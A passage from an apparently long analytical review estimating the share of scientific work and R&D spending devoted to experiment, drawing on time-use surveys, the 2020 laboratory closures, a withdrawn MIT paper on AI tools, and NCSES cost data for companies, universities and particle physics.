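The poll does not show that science as a whole had become less experimental. It compared respondents' work with their own work five years earlier, and many had probably moved into more senior jobs since then. Less time at the bench also does not necessarily mean fewer experiments, because better equipment can shorten each one. The poll also covered only readers of one magazine who chose to answer.

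### AI tools and a withdrawn paper

If AI makes analysis and writing faster, older estimates of these shares will go out of date, because experiment can take a larger share of the week even if experiments take no longer. For example, Ziegenhain, as a first-year postdoc, would have saved about 8 hours of a 51-hour week by halving the time spent on data analysis. If the week had become 8 hours shorter, laboratory work would have risen from 32% to 38% of it. If all 8 hours had gone to the bench, the share would have been 48%.

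Measuring such a change requires records of how the same people spent their time before and after they received the tools. The survey of 637 scientists that Hall reported covered bottlenecks and backlogs instead. In 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), seemed to have the right kind of data. Toner-Rodgers's paper purported to describe an experiment in which an unnamed company gave an AI tool to its materials scientists. It included detailed figures for how the scientists divided their time between generating, judging and testing ideas, and how this division changed.

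On 16 May 2025 MIT announced that, after a confidential internal review, it had concluded that the paper should be withdrawn from public discourse. New Things Under the Sun's *May 2025 Updates* (2025) quotes the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor as saying they have "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the truth of the research.

Matt Clancy had discussed the paper in three articles in New Things Under the Sun, his continually revised review of research on innovation, and he removed it from all three. One had cited it as evidence that AI tools made newly discovered materials more novel, whereas studies of older prediction technologies had found that researchers narrowed their interests. Another had cited its claim that the best scientists benefited from the tool while the least productive gained nothing. The third had used it as a real-world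 example of a theoretical model in which researchers move their effort from automated tasks to those that still need people. Clancy kept that article's argument because the model did not depend on the paper.

Clancy had read the paper carefully and had never seen more comprehensive data. At the time it seemed "almost too good to be true", but not quite. Articles written before May 2025 may still repeat its figures, which are tempting to cite because they appear to answer a question that other studies barely address.

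The figures in Toner-Rodgers's paper are unusable even as rough estimates, because the data may not be genuine. A small or self-selected sample, such as the neuroscience poll, still contains real answers, and a reader can judge how the selection might have affected them. Agreement between Toner-Rodgers's figures and another study would not strengthen either, and any average or forecast that includes these figures needs recalculating without them.

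### Shares by field and career stage

The figures for chemists and postdocs are shares of all working hours, including breaks, while those for neuroscientists are shares of research time only. Removing breaks and social time makes the figures for chemists and postdocs easier to compare. Experiment took between about a fifth and just over a third of the remaining hours. Five of the six rows with figures come from self-selected samples, and four of those describe a single person. A dash means that these studies give no usable number for that share.

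| Field | Career stage | Evidence | Experiment | Experiment, without breaks | Data analysis | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial chemistry, 1957 | Chemists of all ranks, without technicians | Halbert and Ackoff, about 18,000 observations | 30% | 33% | 6% | 5% |
| Neuroscience | Not recorded | Pearson Lab, about 95 self-selected responses | 24% of research time, without piloting | — | 26% of research time | — |
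| Microbial ecology | First-year postdoc | Granato and Ziegenhain, one person | 25% | 29% | 8% | 16% |
| Microbial ecology | Fifth-year postdoc | Granato and colleagues, one person | 18% | 21% | — | — |
| Single-cell genomics | First-year postdoc | Granato and Ziegenhain, one person | 32% | 37% | 32% | 3% |
| Single-cell genomics | Fifth-year postdoc | Granato and colleagues, one person | 27% | 31% | — | — |
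| Plant ecology | Fifth-year postdoc | Granato and colleagues, one person | — | — | — | — |
| Mixed sciences | Magazine readers | Grimwade, 347 self-selected responses | — | — | — | — |
| Research software | Research software engineers | *How time is spent*, ratings from 1 to 10 | — | — | — | — |
| All fields | Doctoral students | None | — | — | — | — |
| All fields | Technicians | None | — | — | — | — |
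| All fields | Professors | Surveys that treat research as one item | — | — | — | — |

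## Research time when laboratories closed in 2020

In March 2020, universities across Europe and the United States closed most of their buildings to slow the spread of COVID-19. Researchers lost access to their laboratories but kept their computers, their data and most of the published literature. The closures can therefore serve as a rough test of how much research depends on laboratories. Researchers in fields that need more physical access should have lost more research time.

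### Hours lost by April 2020

*Quantifying the Immediate Effects of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Scientists* (2020) reports a survey that Myers, Tham and colleagues began on 13 April 2020, about a month after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. They emailed researchers in the United States and Europe who had recently published journal articles, and analysed answers from 4,535 faculty members and other lead investigators. About 64% worked in the United States and the rest in 35 European countries. About 91% said their institution had closed to non-essential staff.

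Respondents estimated their weekly hours before the pandemic and at the time of the survey, and divided them among four activities. Research included planning experiments, collecting and analysing data, and writing.

| Activity | Hours a week before | Hours a week in April 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 23.6 | 17.9 | −24% |
| Teaching | 16.4 | 16.1 | −2% |
| Fundraising | 8.6 | 7.8 | −9% |
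| All other tasks | 12.8 | 12.7 | −1% |
| Total | 61.4 | 54.4 | −11% |

Research accounted for almost 6 of the 7 hours lost. The 61-hour week is longer than the 49 hours that professors reported in the 2022–23 survey, but research took a similar share of each, 38% and 37%.

The respondents came from 20 fields. Myers and colleagues describe the largest and smallest falls in research time but do not give figures for individual fields in their text.

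| Fields | Fall in research time |
|---|---|
| Biochemistry, biological sciences, chemistry and chemical engineering | 30–40% |
| All fields together | 24% |
| Mathematics, statistics, computer science and economics | Smallest falls, probably around 10% |

The 10% figure is an inference from their statement that the falls differed by as much as a factor of four. Even if the figure is slightly wrong, researchers who needed little more than a computer also lost research time, so closed laboratories cannot explain the whole fall in other fields.

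Individuals differed far more than fields did. The standard deviation was 7.4 percentage points between field averages and 50.5 between individuals within fields, so field accounts for only about 2% of the total variance. One respondent in five was spending more time on research than before.

### Children, clinics and low response

Schools closed along with laboratories. In the published version of the study, *Unequal effects of the COVID-19 pandemic on scientists*, scientists with a child aged five or under reported a fall in research time about 17 percentage points larger than otherwise similar scientists without one. No other personal characteristic was associated with as large a difference. Women reported a fall about 5 points larger than men in similar circumstances.

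A comparison of biochemists and mathematicians would partly measure childcare if biochemists had more young children. To account for such differences, Myers and colleagues used a Lasso regression, which selects the variables that best predict an outcome, from a long list that included age, tenure, dependents, location, earlier funding and earlier working hours. The contrast between laboratory fields and theoretical or computational ones remained statistically significant, but most differences between fields shrank, so part of the raw gap reflects who works in each field.

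Researchers whose institution had closed, and who had no exemption, lost hardly any more research time than other respondents, which seems to count against the whole argument. The difference may be small because the comparison averages over all fields, and closures make little difference to theorists. Exempt researchers may also have returned to laboratories without their students. Comparing chemists who could enter their laboratories with chemists who couldn't would be a much better test of the effect of access.

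Clinical duties are harder to separate because the survey counted them under "all other tasks", a category on which clinical scientists and biochemists reported spending more time. Myers and colleagues suggest that some had moved to pandemic work that was not research. If so, laboratory closures did not cause all of the biochemists' lost research time. In the health sciences, the adjusted figures indicated that research time may have increased, perhaps because of COVID-19 studies, but they were also consistent with no change. The April survey had no question about who had taken up such studies.

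Only about 1.6% of the people contacted responded. Myers and colleagues checked with five people they knew on the mailing list, and spam filters had caught the invitation for four of them. Women and parents were overrepresented compared with a national survey of people with American doctorates. These groups reported the largest losses, so the average fall of 24% is probably somewhat too high. The survey over- and under-represented some fields, but in no clear pattern, so this is less of a concern for the comparison between fields.

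Two surveys with better response rates also found disruption to laboratory research. For *COVID-19 and the academy* (2021), Johnson, Feeney and colleagues invited all faculty in biology, biochemistry, and civil and environmental engineering at 20 randomly chosen American research universities. About 21% responded, and 71% of those reported major disruption to laboratory work. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, invited 234,254 researchers to take a survey in October 2020, and 19% responded. According to NIH's *Report of Findings* (2021), 84% of laboratory researchers said they had been less productive than normal since March, compared with 65% of those in epidemiology and public health. These percentages count researchers and do not show how many hours of research were lost.

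### Writing and analysis in place of experiments

Many researchers who could not do their laboratory work in 2020 did other research instead, so the fall in research time does not equal the share of research that needs a laboratory.

*Effects of the COVID-19 pandemic on life scientists* (Korbel and Stegle, 2020) reports an April survey of 881 people, mostly students and other trainees, reached through colleagues in eight countries. About 62% were experimentalists and 34% computational biologists. Nearly half said their research hours had fallen, but 43% were spending more time on data analysis and 45% on writing papers or theses. Among trainees who normally worked at the bench, 72% were taking online courses or using other forms of e-learning, and many were learning to program.

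*Global snapshot of the effects of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Sandhu, Hany and colleagues, 2021) includes similar accounts from materials scientists. When asked about new findings during lockdown, one group of experimentalists said they had done no experiments and had progressed only by writing pending papers and analysing existing data. Another respondent had prepared more than ten papers on earlier research.

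Computational researchers had less need to switch. *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on computational biology early career researchers* attributes their relatively mild disruption to relying less on laboratory equipment and being more familiar with remote-work technology. Even so, only 29% of them rated their productivity at 80% or more in Korbel and Stegle's survey, compared with 10% of bench scientists.

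### What a fall in hours implies

Suppose a biochemist did 24 hours of research a week before the pandemic and 15.6 hours a week in April 2020, a fall of 35%. If the laboratory was completely shut, nothing else changed, and the biochemist did not replace the lost hours with other research, 35% of the biochemist's research time before the pandemic required the laboratory.

But suppose that childcare, anxiety and similar disruptions would have cut the biochemist's research time by 10% even without the closure, roughly as they seem to have done for mathematicians. That would have left 21.6 hours. The closure then accounts for the remaining 6 hours of the fall, or 28% of 21.6.

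Switching raises this figure. If a closure removes a share *s* of research time, and the researcher replaces a fraction *w* of the lost time with other research, the fall that a survey records is

*f* = *s* × (1 − *w*), so *s* = *f* / (1 − *w*).

With a recorded fall of 28%, the share that needed the laboratory depends heavily on *w*:

| Lost laboratory time replaced with other research | Share of research that needed the laboratory |
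|---|---|
| None | 28% |
| A quarter | 37% |
| Half | 56% |
| 70% | 93% |

No survey measured *w*. Korbel and Stegle counted how many people did more writing or analysis, but not how many hours they shifted to those tasks. Myers and colleagues recorded research as a single item, so a scientist who replaced a day of pipetting with a day of writing would report no change in research time.

The 28% is therefore a lower bound on dependence, provided that the calculation has removed every other cause of the fall. The true figure would be higher still because some researchers kept access to their laboratories. Among the materials scientists, 76% could enter during lockdown to check equipment, and some researchers elsewhere had exemptions. The true figure could be lower if the calculation allowed too little for other causes. If childcare or clinical work caused half of the 6 hours attributed to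 the closure, 18.6 hours would have remained without the closure, and the first row of the table would show 16% (3 hours out of 18.6).

Researchers can also depend on a laboratory without working at the bench. A professor who does no bench work can still lose research time when students stop producing results to discuss. The students and technicians who run the experiments probably lost a larger share of their research time, but the main analysis of the April survey excluded them.

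### How long other work can fill the gap

Researchers can replace experiments with writing and analysis only while they have data left to write up or analyse. A laboratory with a year of unpublished results could have stayed busy for months, whereas a new doctoral student might have had nothing to work on. The elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily one input can replace another, is therefore probably higher over a month than over several years.

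The lead investigators seem to have expected their publications to fall by less than their research time. On average, they forecast that the pandemic would reduce their number of publications in 2020 and 2021 by 13%. Those in biology and chemistry forecast a further reduction of 4–10%, still less than the 30–40% of research time they had lost in April 2020.

The same team ran a second survey in January 2021, with 2,447 lead investigators in the analysis. By then, working hours were only about 4% below their level before the pandemic, as Gao, Yin and colleagues (2021) reported in *Potentially long-lasting effects of the pandemic on scientists*. About a third of respondents had worked on COVID-19 in 2020, and their output had barely changed. The others compared 2020 with 2019:

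| Scientists who did no COVID-19 research | Change from 2019 to 2020 |
|---|---|
| New publications | −9% |
| New submissions | −15% |
| New research projects | −36% |

The last figure amounts to about one lost project per scientist, out of roughly three in a normal year. This pattern would be expected if researchers were relying on earlier work, since the number of finished papers would hold steady for a while even as fewer projects began. Gao and colleagues suggest that some researchers were revisiting old data or reviving projects they would otherwise have left alone.

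The results by field fit this explanation less well. The fall in new projects was similar in almost every field, and only biochemists differed significantly from the average. If closed laboratories had caused the fall, it should have been much larger in laboratory sciences than in mathematics or economics. Gao and colleagues think the main causes were common to all scientists. In an earlier version of the paper, *Loss of New Ideas*, they pointed to the lack of face-to-face contact and the psychological toll of the pandemic. The measure is also imprecise, because a "project" may be a single proof in one field and five years of animal work in another, and a chemist can start one without a laboratory.

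Counts of papers are even less informative about laboratories. A paper posted in 2020 often rests on data from 2018 or 2019, so steady output doesn't mean that a field could manage without new data. *The impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on academic productivity* (2021) compared the number of papers posted to a large preprint server with predictions from earlier trends. Output matched the prediction in nearly every field. The clearest exception was quantitative biology, where output rose by 50% because of papers about COVID-19. *Impact of COVID-19 on Astronomy* (2022) found that astronomers' output also rose in the two years from February 2020, compared with similar periods between 2010 and 2019, but this comparison would also pick up any growth that was already under way.

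Most laboratories reopened before their old data ran out, so the 2020 closures don't show what happens after that. The best evidence on longer losses comes from accidents. In *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026) studied about a hundred fires, floods and similar events at research institutions in Europe and North America. They matched 244 affected laboratory heads with similar scientists elsewhere. The affected scientists published 16% less on average, and their output showed no sign of recovery 20 years later.

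Scientists who lost only generic equipment, which they could buy again, had lower output for at most two years. Output fell lastingly when scientists lost things they had made themselves, such as the genetic strains that one laboratory had spent 14 years developing before a fire in 2002. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, likewise found that wartime bombing of university facilities reduced scientific output only temporarily. Baruffaldi and Gaessler suggest that whole departments can recover by renovating or hiring, even when individual scientists do not.

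The 16% suggests that writing, analysis and new equipment could not fully make up for the loss of specialised materials. It does not measure the share of research that needs a laboratory, because these scientists could rebuild, change topic or do other work.

*Survey Says*, an article on a survey taken during the 2020 lockdowns, reports that 65% of laboratories had mostly or completely shut. Many had abandoned long-running experiments, especially with animals and cell cultures. Researchers estimated that they would need six months on average, and up to two years in some cases, to get laboratory work back to a reasonable level, partly because they had to revive frozen cells and breed new animals. A three-month closure could therefore delay a result by much longer, even if the researchers worked productively at their desks throughout.

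## What companies and universities spend on staff, equipment and materials

Research budgets cover many of the people missing from the time surveys. A company's accounts include its technicians' pay, and a university's research accounts include the wages of students and postdocs on funded projects, along with the machines and materials they use. NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* reports that companies performed $722 billion of that total, or 77%.

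Economists often reduce such accounts to two figures. The labor share of R&D is the share of spending that goes to people, whether they think, write or work at the bench. The capital share goes to equipment, buildings and computing. A low capital share could mean that research is mostly thinking, but it could equally mean that people are doing experiments by hand.

### How the surveys sort costs

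NCSES and the US Census Bureau survey companies every year. For 2023 they sampled 46,000 companies with ten or more employees, and 71% of those still eligible gave a complete response, NCSES reports. One coordinator in each company gathers answers from accountants, research managers and personnel staff. Because the sample is so large, sampling error in the national total should be well under 1%. Differences in how companies interpret the definition of R&D and keep their accounts probably cause larger errors, but NCSES does not estimate their size.

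Companies divide their R&D costs into pay, stock awards, temporary staff, materials, several kinds of equipment cost, royalties, purchased services and other costs. The university form has broader categories, and its equipment line covers only items expensive enough to list as assets. Universities report cheaper equipment under "other direct costs" and overheads such as buildings, heating and administration under "indirect costs".

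Companies and universities also report durable equipment differently. If a company and a university each buy a $1 million microscope that will last five years, the university reports $1 million of equipment in the first year and nothing afterwards. The company usually leaves the purchase out of its R&D costs and reports depreciation instead, perhaps $200,000 a year for five years. The two could run identical laboratories and still report very different equipment shares in any one year.

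### American companies in 2022

Companies spent $691.5 billion on the R&D they performed in the United States in 2022, according to NCSES's *Domestic R&D paid for by the company and others*. Of this, $369.9 billion went to salaries and benefits, $71.7 billion to stock-based compensation and $31.0 billion to temporary staff. Together, these labor costs were $472.6 billion, or 68% of the total.

| Cost | All companies, $ billion | All companies | Manufacturing | Other industries |
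|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries, wages and benefits | 369.9 | 53.5% | 51.4% | 56.0% |
| Stock-based compensation | 71.7 | 10.4% | 5.8% | 15.7% |
| Temporary staff | 31.0 | 4.5% | 3.8% | 5.2% |
| **All labor** | **472.6** | **68.3%** | **61.0%** | **76.9%** |
| Materials and supplies | 45.6 | 6.6% | 9.7% | 3.0% |
| Equipment charged to the year's costs | 10.9 | 1.6% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| Leases and rent | 10.9 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
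| Depreciation | 22.6 | 3.3% | 3.8% | 2.7% |
| Royalties and licences | 3.9 | 0.6% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Purchased services other than R&D | 23.1 | 3.3% | 4.0% | 2.6% |
| Everything else | 101.9 | 14.7% | 17.9% | 11.1% |

The labor share would be 53% if it included only salaries and benefits, without stock awards. Stock awards raise labor costs without adding hours of work, and their share of R&D costs ranges from 0.2% in aerospace to 17% at software publishers.

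The last row, "everything else", is a bigger obstacle to measuring spending on experiments, because the survey does not break it down. It came to $102 billion, more than materials, equipment, leases and depreciation combined ($90 billion), and some of it may have paid for experiments.

### Drugs, chips, aircraft and software

The same table gives costs by industry. NCSES assigns each company to a single industry, usually the one in which it does most of its R&D, so the cost of an engineer who writes software for a car maker counts under cars. The last column below covers companies that sell research as a service. More than half of NCSES's estimate for them comes from imputed answers and reweighting to make up for companies that did not respond.

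| 2022 | Drugs | Semiconductors | Aerospace | Software publishers | Research services |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total, $ billion | 116.1 | 49.3 | 35.4 | 50.3 | 39.6 |
| All labor | 54.2% | 63.6% | 61.0% | 80.3% | 54.8% |
| Materials and supplies | 9.4% | 9.5% | 9.4% | 2.1% | 12.2% |
| Equipment, leases and depreciation | 6.1% | 6.8% | 2.0% | 3.4% | 7.3% |
| Purchased services | 7.9% | 0.4% | 2.5% | 4.1% | 8.2% |
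| Royalties and licences | 1.2% | 1.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 21.2% | 18.5% | 25.0% | 10.0% | 17.3% |

Software has by far the highest labor share and drugs the lowest, a gap of 26 points. This is what one would expect if drug research involves more physical experiment, but materials account for only about 7 points of the gap. More than half of it comes from purchased services and "everything else", whose contents are unclear.

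Drug makers test compounds on cells, animals and patients, chip makers process trial wafers, and aerospace companies build and fly prototypes. Their experiments are very different, but all three industries spent between 9.4% and 9.5% of their R&D budgets on materials. These similar shares are not good evidence that the industries do equal amounts of experiment, because the share depends as much on the price of materials as on how often they are used. Makers of steel, aluminium and other primary metals spent 51% of their R&D budgets on materials, and paper makers 38%, probably because a trial run at a mill uses a lot of metal or pulp. Each of these two industries spent only about $1 billion on R&D. Companies that specialise in social science and humanities research spent 10% on materials and supplies, slightly more than drug makers.

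The share spent on materials also depends on who pays. NCSES's *Domestic R&D paid for and performed by the company* shows that aerospace companies funded $13.8 billion of their $35.4 billion of R&D themselves. Subtracting the company-funded costs from the totals gives the costs of the work that customers funded. Materials made up 7% of the company-funded costs and 11% of the customer-funded costs. For makers of navigation and detection instruments, the shares were 8% and 32%.

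That contrast doesn't seem limited to one year. In NCSES's *Domestic R&D paid for by others and performed by the company*, the customer-funded figure for navigation and detection instruments was 34% in 2023. Government customers may order more prototypes, which need parts as well as engineers. Reporting could also contribute, since NCSES lists how large defense contractors classify federally funded R&D among its known sources of error.

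### The break in the figures for 2023

In the 2023 survey, some companies stopped reporting spending that did not meet the survey's definition of R&D. NCSES says this made the 2023 total meaningfully lower than it would have been under the old practices. NCSES has not published the size of the difference and will not revise the figures for 2022 or earlier.

The total still rose by 4.4%, from $692 billion in 2022 to $722 billion in 2023, and would have grown faster if the companies had not changed their reporting. In 2024 it rose another 6.0%, to $765 billion, according to NCSES's online publications catalogue, *Browse Library*. Because of the reporting change, comparing 2024 with 2023 is safer than comparing either year with 2022.

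Costs for 2023 appear in NCSES's *Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey aggregate estimates, by questionnaire reference*, which lists R&D that companies funded themselves separately from R&D that others funded. Adding the two, and removing payments for research that someone else performed, gives $721.8 billion:

| Cost | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All labor | 68.3% | 69.7% |
| Materials and supplies | 6.6% | 6.3% |
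| Equipment, leases and depreciation | 6.4% | 7.0% |
| Purchased services | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Royalties and licences | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Everything else | 14.7% | 12.9% |

The shares hardly changed. The labor share was 69% in 2021, according to that year's edition of NCSES's *Domestic R&D paid for by the company and others*, so the 2023 figure is not unusual. The largest change was in "everything else", which fell by about $9 billion while total spending rose. The companies that tightened their reporting may have removed some of these costs, but others may have moved costs to a more specific line.

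Software strongly affects these averages because it was the focus of about 45% of the R&D that companies performed with their own money in 2023. A national labor share of around 70% is therefore a poor guide to the labor share in chemistry or engineering, and it could rise just because software companies grew faster than others.

### American universities

Universities spent $117.6 billion on R&D in fiscal year 2024, according to NCSES's *Higher education R&D expenditures at institutions in the standard form survey population*. The shares spent on staff, equipment and materials depend on whether the total includes indirect costs.

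| Cost, fiscal 2024 | $ billion | Share of all costs | Share of direct costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries, wages and benefits | 51.5 | 43.8% | 56.4% |
| Capitalized equipment | 3.6 | 3.1% | 3.9% |
| Software | 0.2 | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Passed on to other organisations | 10.5 | 8.9% | 11.5% |
| Other direct costs | 25.5 | 21.7% | 27.9% |
| Indirect costs | 26.2 | 22.3% | — |

The universities' 44% salary share is not comparable with the companies' 68%. Companies have no separate line for indirect costs, and their salary figure includes stock awards and temporary staff. Some of the $10.5 billion that universities passed on to other organisations also paid salaries there.

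The university survey also misses some labor. It covers only R&D for which a university keeps separate accounts, and NCSES tells universities not to add estimated research time. If the teaching budget pays a professor's whole salary, the survey may therefore not include any pay for the hours that professor spends on research. Equipment and materials bought with the professor's grant still count, which lowers the measured labor share.

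These shares changed little between 2010 and 2024. Salaries rose from 42% to 44% of all costs, and capitalized equipment fell from 3.5% to 3.1%.

Even the laboratory closures of 2020 barely show in university spending. For most universities, fiscal 2020 ran from July 2019 to June 2020, so it included about three and a half months of closures. Salaries and equipment spending each rose by 6% that year. Other direct costs, which include supplies, fell by less than 3%, and some of that fall must have come from cancelled travel. Universities kept paying researchers who could not enter their laboratories, whatever work they did at home.

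### Equipment by field

NCSES publishes university spending by field for equipment, but not for salaries or supplies, so only equipment's share can be calculated for each field. The table below shows that share for fiscal 2024, calculated by dividing the equipment amounts in NCSES's *Imputed amounts for total and federally financed higher education R&D equipment expenditures* by its total R&D spending figures for each field.

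| Field | Equipment, $ million | All R&D, $ million | Equipment share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metallurgical and materials engineering | 99 | 1,141 | 8.7% |
| Chemistry | 209 | 2,518 | 8.3% |
| Physics | 238 | 3,107 | 7.7% |
| Materials science | 25 | 349 | 7.1% |
| Chemical engineering | 90 | 1,409 | 6.4% |
| Electrical engineering | 267 | 4,416 | 6.0% |
| Engineering, all branches | 1,086 | 19,271 | 5.6% |
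| Astronomy | 48 | 1,079 | 4.4% |
| Computer science | 162 | 3,956 | 4.1% |
| Earth, air and ocean sciences | 140 | 4,407 | 3.2% |
| Biology and biomedicine | 653 | 20,770 | 3.1% |
| Civil engineering | 59 | 2,097 | 2.8% |
| Humanities | 18 | 926 | 1.9% |
| Mathematics and statistics | 20 | 1,165 | 1.8% |
| Health sciences | 519 | 38,513 | 1.3% |
| Social sciences | 28 | 3,910 | 0.7% |
| All fields | 3,603 | 117,554 | 3.1% |

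Chemistry, physics and materials research are at the top of the table, roughly as one would expect, with equipment shares above 7%. Further down, the table is less plausible as a ranking of how much fields experiment. Biology has a lower equipment share than computer science, even though many biology doctoral students spend their days at the bench, and the health sciences rank below the humanities. A clinical study may need many nurses and hardly any new machines. The figure for mathematics is also uncertain, because NCSES estimated about half of the amount from other data.

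The health sciences account for a third of all university R&D, so they pull the overall share down to 3.1%. The share in a typical chemistry or history department differs from this average.

### A check on some widely quoted shares

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, used the same survey to measure how much American science depends on capital, as an input to a model of economic growth. They estimated that equipment and software make up roughly 4% of direct R&D costs. Their 2020 figures were about 6% for STEM as a whole, 14% for chemistry, 15% for physics and materials science, and 7–11% for branches of engineering.

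In fiscal 2020, universities spent $2.59 billion on capitalized equipment and $0.16 billion on software. Together, these made up 4.1% of their $66.5 billion in direct costs and 3.2% of their $86.3 billion in total costs.

The shares for individual fields are harder to reproduce. Besiroglu and colleagues refer to direct costs in the text but state in a footnote that they divided by total R&D expenditures in each field. The table below compares their figures with the 2024 shares of both total expenditures and direct costs. NCSES's field totals include indirect costs, so the last column assumes that direct costs make up the same 78% of spending in every field.

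| Field | Besiroglu and colleagues, 2020 | Share of all costs, 2024 | Approximate share of direct costs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 14% | 8.3% | 11% |
| Physics | 15% | 7.7% | 10% |
| Materials science | 15% | 7.1% | 9% |
| Branches of engineering | 7–11% | 2.8–8.7% | 4–11% |

Using direct costs closes only part of the gap. Equipment purchases vary from year to year. In computer science, they fell from $137 million in fiscal 2022 to $134 million in 2023, according to successive editions of NCSES's *Higher education R&D expenditures for equipment*, and then rose by a fifth in 2024. But a drop in chemistry's equipment share from 14% of all costs to 8% would be a fall of about 40% in four years, while the share for all fields stayed at about 3%.

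The 6% equipment share for STEM probably excludes the life sciences. Without them, the 2024 share is 4.8% of all costs, or about 6% of direct costs. If STEM included all science and engineering fields, which made up 94% of university R&D in 2024, its equipment share could not be much higher than the share for all fields.

Besiroglu and colleagues also describe their data as covering "NSF-supported STEM R&D", which suggests that they may have used a narrower total for the individual fields. Dividing all equipment spending by federally funded R&D alone would give 14% for chemistry in 2024 but only 11% for physics, so this cannot fully explain their figures either. For current work on chemistry, 8% of all costs, or about 11% of direct costs, is a safer figure than 14%.

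### The OECD's categories and other countries

For international comparisons, the OECD's *Research and Development Statistics* divides R&D spending into labor costs, other current costs, land and buildings, and instruments and equipment. The series goes back to 1981 and reports companies, government, universities and private non-profits separately. It counts capital spending instead of depreciation, so a country that builds several laboratories in one year will seem unusually capital-intensive that year.

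American company accounts need adjusting before anyone compares them with such figures. Companies spent $38.0 billion on long-lived assets for domestic R&D in 2023, according to NCSES's *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion*. The $722 billion total leaves this out but includes $26.6 billion of depreciation. Replacing depreciation with capital spending gives a total of $733.2 billion, which splits roughly as follows:

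| American companies, 2023 | $ billion | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Labor, including temporary staff | 502.9 | 68.6% |
| Other current costs | 192.2 | 26.2% |
| Land and buildings | 5.1 | 0.7% |
| Machinery and equipment | 23.5 | 3.2% |
| Software and other long-lived assets | 9.5 | 1.3% |

On this basis, capital spending was 5% of the total. Adding leases and the equipment that companies charged to the year's costs brings it to 8%. Some economists count every non-labor cost as capital, which raises the share to 31%. A comparison between countries can therefore be badly wrong if one author counts only machines as capital and another counts everything except pay.

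The adjustment matters more in some industries. Drug companies spent $8.2 billion on long-lived R&D assets in 2023, while their depreciation in 2022 was $3.8 billion. Replacing depreciation with the 2023 spending in the 2022 accounts would raise the share for equipment, leases and buildings from 6% to about 10%, though this combines figures from two years.

There is some evidence that capital's share of R&D is also low outside the United States. Besiroglu and colleagues cite an estimate of below 15% for Belgian companies. That estimate comes from a statistical model of how companies produce new knowledge, so it is not directly comparable with a share of spending.

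### Why the capital share is not the share of experiment

Wages for bench work are probably the largest part of the difference. In 2023, American companies employed 2.13 million people in R&D. Of these, 502,000 (24%) were technicians, whose pay all counts as labor. If a company replaced ten technicians with a robot and ran the same experiments, its capital share would rise.

The cost of university laboratory buildings is included in indirect costs, which were seven times as large as spending on capitalized equipment in fiscal 2024. A chemistry building needs ventilation, safety systems and a lot of power, and much of that cost exists only because people do experiments there. But indirect costs also include accountants and libraries, so only part of them counts as spending on experiment.

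Annual spending figures also leave out equipment that a university bought in earlier years. A microscope bought in 2015 may still run every day in 2024, but it adds nothing to equipment spending for 2024. If a chemistry department buys a spectrometer that biologists also use, the whole purchase may count under chemistry. Physicists and astronomers do some of their most expensive experiments at accelerators and telescopes that have their own budgets, and a university's equipment spending may not include those budgets.

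Some equipment, such as a historian's scanner or a theorist's computer, has little to do with experiment. AI companies experiment by running trial versions of their models on computers, but the cost of those computers may appear under equipment, leases, depreciation or purchased services.

Outsourcing moves the cost of experiments from one company's accounts to another's. When a drug maker pays a contractor to run a trial, the contractor reports the work as its own R&D, split between its own staff and materials, and the drug maker leaves the payment out of its figures for the R&D it performed. If the drug maker buys a routine test that does not itself count as R&D, it reports the cost under purchased services. In 2023, companies spent $45.3 billion of their own money on domestic R&D that others performed, about 7% of the domestic R&D they funded.

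Very small companies can spend a much higher proportion of their R&D budgets on outsourced work. NCSES's *Domestic R&D costs, by selected industry and type of cost* covers businesses with one to nine employees and includes their payments to others in the total. Those specialising in biotechnology research spent 40% of their R&D budgets in 2023 on work by others, 33% on salaries and 8% on materials. If outsourced work is excluded, salaries account for 55% of the remaining spending and materials for 13%. Neither set of percentages shows how much of the outsourced work was experiment.

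A rough calculation shows how much these gaps matter. Suppose that all spending on materials, equipment, leases and depreciation supports experiments, and that purchased services and "everything else" do not. The share of experiment then depends on how much of the labor cost pays for bench time:

| Part of labor cost that pays for bench time | Drugs, 2022 | Semiconductors, 2022 | Aerospace, 2022 |
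|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 16% | 11% |
| A quarter | 29% | 32% | 27% |
| Half | 43% | 48% | 42% |

The assumption about wages changes the result by about 30 percentage points, and the choice of industry changes it by no more than 6. The industrial chemists whom Halbert and Ackoff studied in 1957 spent 30% of their working time on experiment. That would put them between the second and third rows, but the figure excludes technicians and is almost 70 years old.

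The assumption about the remaining costs matters nearly as much. Purchased services and "everything else" made up 29% of drug companies' R&D spending. If all of that paid for experiments, experiments would account for 45% of the industry's R&D spending when no labor costs are counted as experimental, and 72% when half are.

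## Fields with separate budgets for experiments: accelerators, telescopes and clinical trials

Accelerators, telescopes and clinical trials cost so much that funders and companies budget for them separately. This makes spending on experiment easier to identify than in an ordinary laboratory, where the accounts don't separate pay for bench work from other salaries. The separate budgets still include some work other than experiment, so shares calculated from them need correcting.

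### The American particle physics budget

The US Department of Energy provides about 85% of American funding for particle physics, according to Rameika (2026), in *High Energy and Nuclear Physics (HENP)*, a presentation by the head of the department's programme. For fiscal 2026, which ended in September, Congress gave the programme $1,235 million. Rameika divides this into research (35%), facility operations (32%) and projects (33%). The Department of Energy's *High Energy Physics FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, which sets out the department's request for the following year, allows a finer split:

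| | Fiscal 2026, $ million | Share | Fiscal 2027 request, $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory and interdisciplinary research | 44.0 | 3.6% | 21.8 | 1.9% |
| Research by teams working on experiments | 144.3 | 11.7% | 67.6 | 6.0% |
| Research on accelerators, detectors and computing | 242.2 | 19.6% | 193.5 | 17.3% |
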